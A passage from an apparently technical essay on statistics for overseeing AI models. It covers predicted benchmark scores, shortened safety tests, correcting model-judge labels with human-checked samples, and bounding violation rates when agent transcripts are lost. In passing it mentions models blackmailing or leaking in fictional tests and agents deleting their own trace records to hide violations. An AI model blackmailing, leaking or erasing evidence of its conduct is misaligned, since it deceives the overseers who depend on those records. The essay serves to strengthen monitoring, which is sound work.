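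Predicted scores can also make a model look safer than it is. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models with more general knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). A predictor that relies mainly on general capability would wrongly predict that stronger models are better at avoiding such behaviour.

Prediction would probably also miss a regression. Suppose an update raises a model's coding and mathematics scores by 2 points but damages its safety training, so that it refuses 80% of harmful requests instead of 95%. BenchPress bases its predictions only on the scores entered, so if the evaluator enters the new coding and mathematics scores and leaves the refusal test blank, the predicted refusal rate will stay about the same or rise slightly. Even if someone then measured the refusal rate, 80%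 would fall only just outside a typical 90% interval around a prediction of 95%. Reusing the old version's score would also miss the drop, so a safety test meant to catch regressions has to be run on every version.

### Running part of a benchmark

Evaluators can also save money by running a new model on only some of a benchmark's questions and using other models' answers to estimate its results on the rest. Each new model then has at least some measured results on that benchmark.

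Many of these methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct (or safe) answer is

$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fit a model of this kind to the answers of 2,211 language models on up to 12,032 questions. The method needs only the answers that exist, so different language models can take different questions.

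*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to six safety benchmarks. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that should be most informative, usually one the model has about an even chance of passing. Where this method could reproduce the full benchmark's ranking with a correlation above 0.90, it needed at least 80% fewer questions. The reduction reached 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions.

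A shortened test can rank models well and still miss regressions. The program tends to skip questions that nearly every model handles safely, because they do little to rank the models. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed subsets that any model could take, they removed questions on which the models' answers barely varied. Given the numbers of models they used, these were questions that every model answered alike. If a new model became the first to give dangerous instructions in response to one of them, the shortened test would not detect it. An overseer looking for regressions should therefore add back some questions that all earlier models passed.

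Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use a different approach that also gives a trustworthy average. They run the new model on a random sample of questions, predict its results on all of them by matrix completion, and use the sample to measure how far off the predictions are:

$$\hat\theta=\text{average prediction on all questions}+\text{average of (actual}-\text{predicted) on the sample}$$

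Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model answers a random 100, getting 64% right. The predictions average 72% on those 100 and 70% on all 1,000. They are 8 points too high on the answered questions, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. Filling the 900 blanks with predictions would give about 69%. The correction is fair only if each sampled question's prediction is fitted without the new model's answer to that question. Fisch and colleagues therefore split the sample into parts and hold out one part at a time.

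Poor predictions make this method less useful but do not bias its estimates in large samples. At best, it narrowed confidence intervals by 30%, about as much as doubling the sample would. In the example, that would shrink the interval from about ±9 points, using the 100 answers alone, to between ±6 and ±7. This is a much smaller saving than 99.9%, but the estimate remains valid even for a model unlike any other if the sample is random. The same kind of correction works for labels from a model judge.

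### How leaderboards treat a blank

The maintainers of a leaderboard that combines several benchmarks into one score must decide how to handle models with missing scores. In an invented example, model A scored 80 and 60 on two benchmarks and has no score on a third, harder one. Model B scored 78, 58 and 30 on the same three. A completion method predicts 32 for A's missing score, with a 90% interval of 27 points.

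| Treatment of the blank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average whatever scores each model has | 70.0 | 55.3 |
| Drop the third benchmark for both | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Count the blank as zero | 46.7 | 55.3 |
| Fill in the prediction | 57.3 | 55.3 |
| Fill in the prediction and show its interval | 52.8 to 61.8 | 55.3 |

Averaging the available scores is the worst choice, because it rewards A for skipping a hard test. It is equivalent to giving A a 70 on that test, the average of its other scores, which is implausibly high given that B scored 30. Dropping the benchmark for both models is fair to them but discards a measurement of B. With many models and many missing scores, this approach may leave few benchmarks on which to compare them.

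Counting the blank as zero assigns the lowest possible score, which gives the lower of the worst-case bounds. This gives developers a strong reason to publish, but it penalizes small developers who could not afford the test. The resulting 46.7 reflects that penalty, and a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of A's ability.

Filling in the prediction is probably closest to the truth if the score is missing for an innocent reason. It puts A ahead of B by 2 points, but that lead depends entirely on a score nobody measured, and the interval is too wide to settle the order. A leaderboard that prints only the 57.3 also gives A's developer a reason to run the test privately and publish the result only if it is above 32.

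One remedy is to rank models by the lower end of the interval. A would then score 52.8 and rank below B, and its developer would gain by publishing any score above 18.5. A developer who knew the score was below 18.5 would still do better to leave the cell blank. For a test that matters to safety, the leaderboard's operator should therefore run the test or leave the model unranked.

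## Correcting model-assigned labels with a human-checked sample

An overseer can correct a model judge the way CollabEval corrects predicted benchmark answers, by having people check a random sample of the transcripts it has labelled. Dell and Rambachan treat this as a missing-data problem. The human label is the missing value, the judge's label is its imputation, and the checked transcripts are the validation sample.

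### How model judges go wrong

Strong model judges can agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but their errors are systematic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that judges tend to favour answers that are longer, that appear in a particular position in the prompt, or that they wrote themselves. Better prompting removes only part of the problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried nine ways of reducing bias on five judge models, and the best combination reached 71.0% agreement.

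Prompt wording can also determine the result. Dell and Rambachan cite a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies, in which a few rewordings of the prompt could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still produce unreliable totals. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 97% agreement can give a score that is 3 points too high or too low if all its errors go in one direction. Top models often differ by less than that. The judge can also rank models in reverse order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them are right wherever the judge is right. They differ only on the questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

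### The corrected average

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, with none lost, and a judge flags 300 of them (3.0%) as rule violations. Reviewers check a further 400 transcripts, drawn at random from the same batch, which the judge has also labelled:

| | Humans find a violation | Humans find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Judge does not flag it | 10 | 378 | 388 |
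| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The judge raises few false alarms but misses half of the violations. Let $Y_i$ be the human verdict on a transcript and $\hat Y_i$ the judge's, with 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The corrected estimate of the violation rate is the judge's average on the $N$ unchecked transcripts plus the average difference between human and judge on the $n$ checked ones:

$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unchecked}}\hat Y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}}\left(Y_i-\hat Y_i\right)$$

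The judge's verdicts have the same expected average in a random sample as in the unchecked transcripts. The two averages therefore cancel in expectation, which leaves the expected human verdict however biased the judge is. In the example, the estimate is 3.0% + (20 − 12)/400 = 5.0%.

The two parts come from separate transcripts, so their variances add:

$$V(\hat Q)=\frac{V(\hat Y)}{N}+\frac{V(Y-\hat Y)}{n}=\frac{0.0291}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.0296}{400}=7.7\times10^{-5}$$

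The second term makes up 96% of the total. It depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree, which they do on 12 of the 400 transcripts.

| Method | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 3.0% ± 0.3 points |
| Humans only | 5.0% ± 2.1 points |
| Judge corrected with the human sample | 5.0% ± 1.7 points |

The judge-only interval is by far the narrowest, but it treats the labels the judge filled in as if humans had assigned them. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 618 human labels, so the judge's labels add as much precision as about 218 more human checks would.

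Only the width of the interval shows whether the judge contributed anything, because the average can be correct even when the judge contributes nothing. If the judge flagged nothing, the formula would give 0% + 20/400, which is again 5.0%, but with the humans-only interval of ± 2.1 points. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits judges used in occupational research, makes the same point by replacing the judge's scores with a constant.

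### An older formula under a new name

Reviewers often want to check some transcripts more heavily than others. If transcript $i$ has a known chance $\pi_i$ of being checked, and $R_i$ is 1 when someone checked it, the estimate over all $N$ transcripts, now including the checked ones, becomes

$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat Y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i-\hat Y_i\right)\right]$$

Statisticians call this the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator, and its theory dates to the 1990s. "Inverse-probability" refers to the weight $1/\pi_i$, which lets each checked transcript represent similar unchecked ones, and "augmented" refers to the added predictions. When every transcript has the same chance of being checked, the estimator reduces to the corrected average. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced that average to machine learning as "prediction-powered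 inference". Dell and Rambachan note that its formula matches the older one. Researchers use the same correction on satellite maps, with ground measurements in place of human labels.

Weighting the checked transcripts can greatly change the estimate. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the 300 flagged transcripts and find 167 violations, then check 200 of the 9,700 unflagged ones and find 5. Each checked transcript represents 1.5 transcripts in the flagged group and 48.5 in the unflagged group. Starting from the 300 flagged transcripts, the correction subtracts about 50 for the 33 false alarms and adds about 243 for the 5 misses, which gives 493 violations, or 4.9%. Without weights, the correction would be (172 − 200)/400, or −7 percentage points, and would lower the model's 3% violation rate to −4%.

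This design also produces a wider interval (± 2.1 points) than 400 random checks would. Most of the uncertainty comes from violations the judge missed, and only 200 of the checks could reveal them. Dell and Rambachan suggest oversampling transcripts that are hard to label, such as those on which several models disagree.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have a different correction for imperfect medical tests, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of clean transcripts it leaves unflagged. If the true violation rate is $Q$, the judge's expected flag rate is

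$$p=q_1Q+(1-q_0)(1-Q)$$

Solving for $Q$ gives

$$\hat Q=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, sensitivity is 10/20 = 0.5 and specificity is 378/380 = 0.9947. The formula gives (0.03 + 0.9947 − 1)/(0.9947 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.0247/0.4947, which is again 5.0%.

The agreement is expected, because the judge flags 3.0% of both the checked and the unchecked transcripts. But *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula that yields an interval of ± 2.7 points. That is wider than the humans-only interval, so the company would do better to ignore the judge than to use it this way. The interval is so wide because dividing by 0.49 roughly doubles every error in the numerator, and because the sensitivity estimate is based on only 20 violations.

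That second weakness is easier to fix here than with the corrected average. Sensitivity depends only on real violations, so the company could add known ones from an archive of past incidents. With 100 known violations instead of 20, and the judge still catching half, the interval would shrink to about ± 1.8 points. This works only if the judge is as likely to catch an archived violation as a new one.

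### Which estimate is tighter

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, with a large random sample, the corrected average always has a smaller variance than the sensitivity-specificity estimate unless the judge is perfect. They also examined a tuned version, called PPI++, which multiplies the judge's labels by a weight $w$:

$$\hat Q_w=\bar Y_{\text{checked}}+w\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{unchecked}}-\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

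A weight of 1 gives the corrected average, and a weight of 0 gives the humans-only estimate. In the example, the best weight is 0.78, which narrows the interval only from ± 1.72 to ± 1.68 points. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is nearly the same as replacing the judge's verdicts with better imputed values: 0.83 (10 of 12) for each flag and 0.026 (10 of 388) for each missing flag.

Tuning the weight matters more when the judge is poor. If the judge had raised 40 false alarms among the 400 checked transcripts instead of 2, the plain correction would give an interval of ± 3.4 points, much wider than the interval from human labels alone. Using the best weight, about 0.16, would bring the interval back to ± 2.1 points.

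Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 cases, of which humans labelled 1% to 10%. The judges had sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the plain correction. With the weakest judge, the intervals from the sensitivity-specificity method were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

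They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged between 414 and 494 comparisons for each of three model pairs, and the methods could use 10% of the human votes. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits, with 90% intervals for the win rate:

| Method | Coverage | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0% in the worst cases | not comparable |
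| Tuned correction | close to 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Plain correction | somewhat above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The tuned correction clearly performs best, but a simple interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision in this test. The judges' sensitivity and specificity mostly summed to between 1.1 and 1.5, where random guessing gives 1.

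Lee and colleagues calculated when the sensitivity-specificity method beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Even when both are 95%, the method helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, so it doesn't help in most searches for rare violations. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

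### When the checked sample is out of date

Human labels are expensive, so a company may want to reuse its 400 checked transcripts next month. Lee and colleagues argue that the sensitivity-specificity method is better suited to such reuse. In their simulation, the judge's error rates stayed the same and the true accuracy was 50%, while accuracy in the checked data ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the sensitivity-specificity estimate remained unbiased.

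The advantage depends on what has changed. The table applies the old 400 checks to a new batch of 10,000 transcripts:

| Change in the new batch | True rate | Judge only | Humans only | Corrected average | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Violations double | 10.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| The judge catches half as many | 5.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
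| Both | 10.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

When violations double, the judge misses twice as many, but the corrected average still adds only the old correction of 2.0 points. Its interval, 5.7% to 9.2%, excludes the true rate. The sensitivity-specificity estimate is right, but its interval is wider, at ± 4.7 points. When the judge gets worse, for example because transcripts have become longer, the corrected average does better than the sensitivity-specificity estimate. A new version of the agent could easily change both the violation rate and how hard its violations are to spot.

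Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the judge's error rates vary with the model it judges. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. It measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula above. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a score of only 0.09 when it graded Gemma and 0.38 when it graded Qwen.

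Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than the other model. The judge's uncorrected labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. This correction increased the error because it divided a mismatch between the models by a small number. The tuned correction, which used a separate checked sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still excluded the true difference of 4.8.

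Mathematics looked safer because the measured difference in judge quality between the two models could have been due to chance. But using shared error rates made Gemma appear 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore uses the measures of judge quality to warn against sharing a sample, but not to justify sharing one.

A company can check for drift by comparing how often the judge flags old and new transcripts. A rise from 3.0% to 5.5% would be clear evidence of a change. The fall to 1.8% could be due to chance, since the old sample contains only 12 flags. In the last row of the table, the flag rate stays the same even though the true rate is at least twice every method's estimate, so only new human checks would reveal the problem.

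### How many human labels a judge can save

With unlimited judge labels, the best unbiased correction multiplies the effective size of the human sample by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that this factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so in that case judge labels can replace at most half of the human labels.

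To see why, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 10 of the answers. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead accepts some of the wrong answers, the factor is lower. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw factors above 2 only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

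For rule violations, the limit applies unless the judge's rate of agreement with humans is higher than the agent's rate of compliance. In the example, the judge agrees with the reviewers on 97% of transcripts and the agent complies in 95%, so the limit does not apply, but the factor is still only 1.67. If the agent broke a rule in 1% of sessions, the judge would need more than 99% agreement to avoid the limit. Judges therefore save the least human work when violations are rare, which is also when people have to read the most transcripts to find one.

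Having the model judge more transcripts soon adds little precision. In the example, increasing the number of unchecked transcripts from 10,000 to a million would narrow the interval only from ± 1.72 to ± 1.69 points. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) likewise found that a fixed human sample limits precision more as the number of judge comparisons grows.

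Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured the effect on a shopping search benchmark. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries cost $946 and reduced the error to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human-labelled queries would. Labels for 3,000 queries reduced it almost as much and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query. In a live search system, combining 100 human labels with 8,400 labels from an LLM judge gave a ranking of three versions that a later customer trial confirmed. The judge's labels alone could not separate the versions.

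The limit applies only to unbiased methods, so a method that accepts some bias may be able to beat it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. In the example, the judge caught 10 of 20 violations, so its sensitivity would have to lie between about 38% and 62%. This restriction makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it if the true value lies outside the range.

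This reduced the mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were few. A 30% reduction is roughly equivalent to having 40% more human labels, which is useful but far from enough to replace the reviewers. The method is better suited to an overseer who wants the best single estimate than to one who has to defend an interval.

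Dell and Rambachan write that a couple of hundred careful annotations are often enough for a yes-or-no label if the judge is reasonably accurate. In the example, 200 checks would give an estimate of 5.0% ± 2.4 points, which is enough to show that the rate exceeds 2% but not to detect a rise from 5% to 6%.

### Samples that cannot support the correction

Reviewers often check only the transcripts that the judge flags. Here, they would confirm about 10 in every 12 flags and lower the estimate from 3.0% to 2.5%, further from the true rate of 5.0%. Weighting cannot correct this error, because unflagged transcripts had no chance of being checked. Dell and Rambachan warn of the same problem when researchers use keywords to choose which texts to annotate.

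A random sample also stops being a fair test if the company has used it to improve the judge. If engineers rewrite the prompt until the judge agrees with the 400 human verdicts, the judge will probably make fewer errors on those transcripts than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. The engineers need a separate sample for revising the prompt.

Any errors the reviewers make carry over into the result. If they miss one violation in five, the sample contains 25 violations, not the 20 they found, and the true rate is about 6.3%. Checking more transcripts in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Dell and Rambachan write that a model with arbitrary errors cannot be corrected using data that also has arbitrary errors, and they recommend a small sample that experts label under close supervision.

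Mistakes that reviewers share with the judge are worse still. Suppose the reviewers see the judge's verdict first and accept half of its misses. They would find 15 violations instead of 20, and the estimate would fall to 3.8% ± 1.3 points. The interval would narrow because the reviewers and the judge disagree less, so the worse procedure would look more precise. Hiding the judge's verdict from the reviewers avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

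If nobody can produce trusted labels, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a correction that uses several imperfect judges. The correction assumes the judges' errors are independent once the analyst accounts for features such as how difficult each text is. This is a weaker assumption than full independence, but judges with similar training may still share mistakes that those features do not explain. The paper describes this approach and human validation as complementary, with human validation preferable when someone can collect trusted labels and the independence assumption is doubtful.

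### Records with several missing fields

The correction so far assumes that only the human label is missing. Real records often have several kinds of gap. Some sessions may lack a human verdict, others the tool log, and others both. Zhao and Candès (2025), in *Imputation-Powered Inference*, extend the method to such records. The steps are:

1. Group the incomplete records by which fields are missing.
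2. Fill the missing fields with any imputation model, trained on separate data.
3. For each group, take the complete records, hide the same fields and fill them with the same model.
4. Use the fills on the complete records to correct for the model's average error in that group.
5. Give each group a weight, so that groups the model fills badly count for less.

For an average, the result is

$$\hat Q=\bar X+\sum_{k}w_k\left(\bar f_k-\bar f_k^{\,\text{hidden}}\right)$$

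Here $\bar X$ is the average of the complete records, $\bar f_k$ is the average of group $k$ after filling in its missing fields, and $\bar f_k^{\,\text{hidden}}$ is the average of the complete records after hiding those same fields and filling them in. With one group and one missing field, this is the tuned correction for a model judge.

Zhao and Candès tested the method on US census data by estimating how income rises with schooling. They used 2,000 complete records and 10 to 50 times as many incomplete ones, from which values had been removed at random. When they treated the filled-in values as observed, fewer than 20% of the nominal 90% intervals contained the right answer. The corrected intervals had valid coverage, and matching their width using complete records alone would have required up to four times as many of them. Without tuned weights, it would have required only about twice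 as many.

The method's guarantee holds for the whole population only if values are missing completely at random (MCAR). Otherwise the method can describe only records like the complete ones, and only if, for each pattern of missing fields, the average imputed value matches the average imputed when the same fields are hidden in complete records. Zhao and Candès provide a test for this match, which generalizes the comparison of the judge's flag rates. On data from 1,760 allergy patients, 429 of them with complete records, one regression passed the test (p = 0.92) and another failed (p = 0.002).

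An overseer may need results about incomplete records rather than complete ones, since sessions in which something broke are probably the ones with missing fields. The method also needs some complete records that resemble the incomplete ones. Neither a judge nor a reviewer can read a missing transcript, so someone would first have to recover a random sample of the 2,000 lost sessions.

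## When the gap depends on what was lost

Recovering a random sample of lost transcripts may be slow or impossible, and in the meantime the company has to decide whether to keep its agent. If violating sessions were more likely to be lost than clean ones, the data are missing not at random (MNAR) and the 1.0% violation rate among surviving sessions is too low. Researchers have found agents deleting their own trace records, so an overseer has to take this possibility seriously. Other fields have the same problem. Clouds can hide the wettest days from a satellite, and a crew may switch off its ship's tracker before fishing illegally.

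### Why the records cannot settle it

The company's records hold 80 sessions with a violation, 7,920 without one, and 2,000 gaps. Four very different histories would each produce exactly these numbers:

| True violations | Share of violating sessions lost | Share of clean sessions lost | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 240 | 66.7% | 18.9% | 2.4% |
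| 2,080 | 96.2% | 0% | 20.8% |

All four fit the records perfectly, and a million sessions with the same proportions would not help to choose between them.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds in general. For any MNAR model that an analyst fits to incomplete data, there is a missing-at-random (MAR) model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The proof splits the fitted model into three factors, where $r$ is the pattern of gaps:

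$$f(y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}},r)=f(r)\;f(y_{\text{obs}}\mid r)\;f(y_{\text{mis}}\mid y_{\text{obs}},r)$$

An analyst can check the first two factors against the data, since they describe how often each pattern of gaps occurs and what the observed values look like when it does. The third factor describes the missing values and comes entirely from the model's assumptions. The proof replaces it with $f(y_{\text{mis}}\mid y_{\text{obs}})$, in which the pattern of gaps adds no information about the missing values beyond what the observed values provide. That makes the model MAR. The replacement doesn't change how well the model fits the observed data, because calculating the fit involves summing over every possible set of missing values, and both versions of the third factor then sum to 1. In the session example, the replacement turns the history with 240 violations into the one with 100.

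Two models that fit equally well may not be equally believable, and the MAR counterpart often has a form that nobody would have proposed. Some questions about the gaps can be tested. For example, the company can check whether loss depends on session length, because it has the length of every session. Statisticians have published tests of MAR against MNAR, but these tests assume a particular MNAR model, which the data cannot confirm, so the choice between MAR and MNAR has to rest on knowledge from outside the records.

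### Worst-case bounds

The safest response is to assume nothing about the lost sessions. The violation rate is 0.8% (80/10,000) if none of them contained a violation and 20.8% (2,080/10,000) if all of them did. The true rate for these 10,000 sessions must lie in that range, provided the reviewers' verdicts are right.

The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the transcripts are missing. For a score from 1 to $M$, the width is $M-1$ times the missing share, so if a fifth of the ratings on a five-point satisfaction scale are missing, the bounds on the average rating are 0.8 points apart. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) derive these bounds in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* and show that they are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is certain to hold without a further assumption.

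Bounds are tighter when few results are missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real open-source projects. The score left out 23 problems, listed in a footnote, whose solutions did not pass reliably on OpenAI's infrastructure. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 of the remaining 477 problems, and its score on all 500 would have been between 71.5% (if it solved none of the 23) and 76.1% (if it solved all of them).

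Claude Opus 4.1, which came out the same month, scored 74.5% (InfoQ, 2025), and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* announcement notes that the company's models were scored on all 500 problems. GPT-5 appeared to lead by 0.4 points, but it would have fallen behind if it had solved 15 or fewer of the 23 unmeasured problems. At its usual success rate it would have solved about 17, so solving about two fewer than that would have erased its lead.

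The omission probably mattered less than the bounds allow. The research group Epoch AI leaves 16 problems out of its own tests, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page makes a similar calculation, finding that they could change a score by 3.2 points in the worst case. But models had already solved 11 of the 16 in other runs, and dropping all 16 changes GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. A lead of 0.4 points on 500 problems could also easily be due to chance. The comparison is now out of date, since the top score had reached 97% by September 2026, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, which has archived the benchmark.

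### How different the lost sessions would have to be

The company's 2% limit lies inside its bounds of 0.8% to 20.8%, so it cannot decide from the bounds alone whether to withdraw the agent. A more useful measure is the tipping point, which is how much worse the lost sessions would have to be than the surviving ones to push the rate over the limit.

An analyst finds it by first filling the gaps as if they were MAR and then shifting the filled values by a chosen amount. Van Buuren illustrates this with blood pressure in *Nonignorable missing data*. In his invented population, 35% of the lowest readings are missing and none of the highest, so the missing readings are on average 13 mmHg lower than the observed ones. He therefore regards shifts of 5 or 10 mmHg as most likely, 15 as extreme and 20 as too extreme.

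For a violation rate, multiplying is more natural than adding. If lost sessions contain violations $k$ times as often as surviving ones, the rate is

$$\frac{80+20k}{10{,}000}$$

| $k$ | Violations among the lost sessions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 60 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 120 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 160 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20.8% |

The rate reaches the 2% limit at $k=6$. The margin is smaller than this suggests because the 8,000 surviving sessions only estimate the agent's usual rate, and the number of violations among the lost sessions would vary around its average. With both sources of uncertainty included, the upper end of a 95% interval reaches 2% at about $k=4.6$.

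The tipping point also depends on what the company already knows about the lost sessions. When the logging software cut off long sessions, session length alone predicted 46 violations among the lost sessions, or 2.3 times the surviving rate. The lost sessions would then need only 2.6 times that many violations to reach the limit. Quoting $k=6$ would make the conclusion look more robust than it is, because session length already accounts for a factor of 2.3.

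In the blood pressure example, a shift of 13 mmHg in the missing readings moves the overall average by only 1.6 mmHg, because 88% of the readings are present. Missing data can matter more when the events being counted are rare. The company has 80% of its transcripts, but the missing 20% could still contain most of the violations.

A comparison between two agents needs a separate value of $k$ for each. Van Buuren reports that regulators like to vary the shift separately for each treatment group in a trial. A company comparing an old and a new version of its agent should do the same, because violating sessions may be missing more often for the new version than for the old one.

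### Modelling the loss

An analyst can also write down a full model of the outcome and the gaps together. There are two ways to build one:

$$\text{selection model:}\quad P(Y,R)=P(Y)\,P(R\mid Y)$$

$$\text{pattern-mixture model:}\quad P(Y,R)=P(Y\mid R)\,P(R)$$

A selection model describes everyone's outcomes and then how the chance of a gap depends on the outcome. A pattern-mixture model describes the outcomes of observed and missing cases separately and then combines them. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, so both can describe the same situation, though it can sound quite different in each. The claim that lost sessions violate six times as often as observed ones is in pattern-mixture form. In the equivalent selection model, 120 of 200 violating sessions were lost (60%), along with 1,880 of 9,800 clean ones (19%). Violating sessions were therefore about three times as likely to be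 lost, which sounds less far-fetched than a factor of six. An engineer who knows how the logs failed may also find this ratio easier to judge.

Some models go further and estimate the dependence from the data. The Heckman model, which economists often use, assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve and that the chance of a response changes with the outcome along a particular curve. If the observed values look like a bell curve with too few values on one side, the model attributes the shortfall to missing data. The estimate is only as good as the assumed shape, and yes-or-no verdicts have no such shape.

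A model can fit the observed data perfectly and still fill the gaps badly. Molenberghs and colleagues reanalysed a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. The aim was to predict the share of people who would turn out and vote yes, but many respondents had answered "don't know". Two MNAR models matched the observed answers exactly but filled in the missing ones very differently. Across a family of nine models, the predicted share ranged from 74.1% to 89.2%. The actual result was 88.5%, close to the MAR estimates of 88.3% and 89.2%.

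They take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis. But it is only one case, and people who told a pollster "don't know" had no obvious reason to hide a particular answer. An agent that erases evidence of its violations would have such a reason, so MAR's success in Slovenia is little evidence that it would work on the gaps that agent leaves.

Machine-learning models of the gaps have the same weakness, and the usual way of testing them can conceal it. In *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random*, Sim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to learn the pattern of gaps along with the data. They started from complete datasets and deleted values by an MNAR rule, so they knew the true answers. They then hid some of the remaining values, as an ordinary test would, and compared the errors on the two sets. On electricity data, the average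 error was 0.663 for the deleted values and 0.124 for the hidden ones, a ratio of about five. The ratio was about 2.8 for share prices and 1.5 for road traffic.

Modelling the pattern cut the error on the missing values in the electricity data by 15% compared with the best rival method. But if a company tests its imputer by hiding verdicts on surviving sessions, the error on the lost sessions could still be several times higher than its estimate, and the company would not know by how much.

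### A second measurement that survives

Another record can reveal something about the lost values if it covers every case. Statisticians call such a record a shadow variable if it is related to the outcome but has no further connection with the gaps once the outcome is known.

The permission system's alerts could play this role. Among the surviving sessions, 72 violating and 28 clean ones had an alert, while 8 violating and 7,892 clean ones did not. Suppose the alert log shows that 150 of the 2,000 lost sessions had an alert. Let $w_1$ be the number of lost violating sessions for each surviving one, and $w_0$ the same ratio for clean sessions. If alerts affect loss only through the verdict, then

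$$72w_1+28w_0=150$$

$$8w_1+7{,}892w_0=1{,}850$$

The solution is $w_1\approx1.99$ and $w_0\approx0.23$. The lost sessions then contain about $80\times1.99=159$ violations, and the overall rate is 2.4%.

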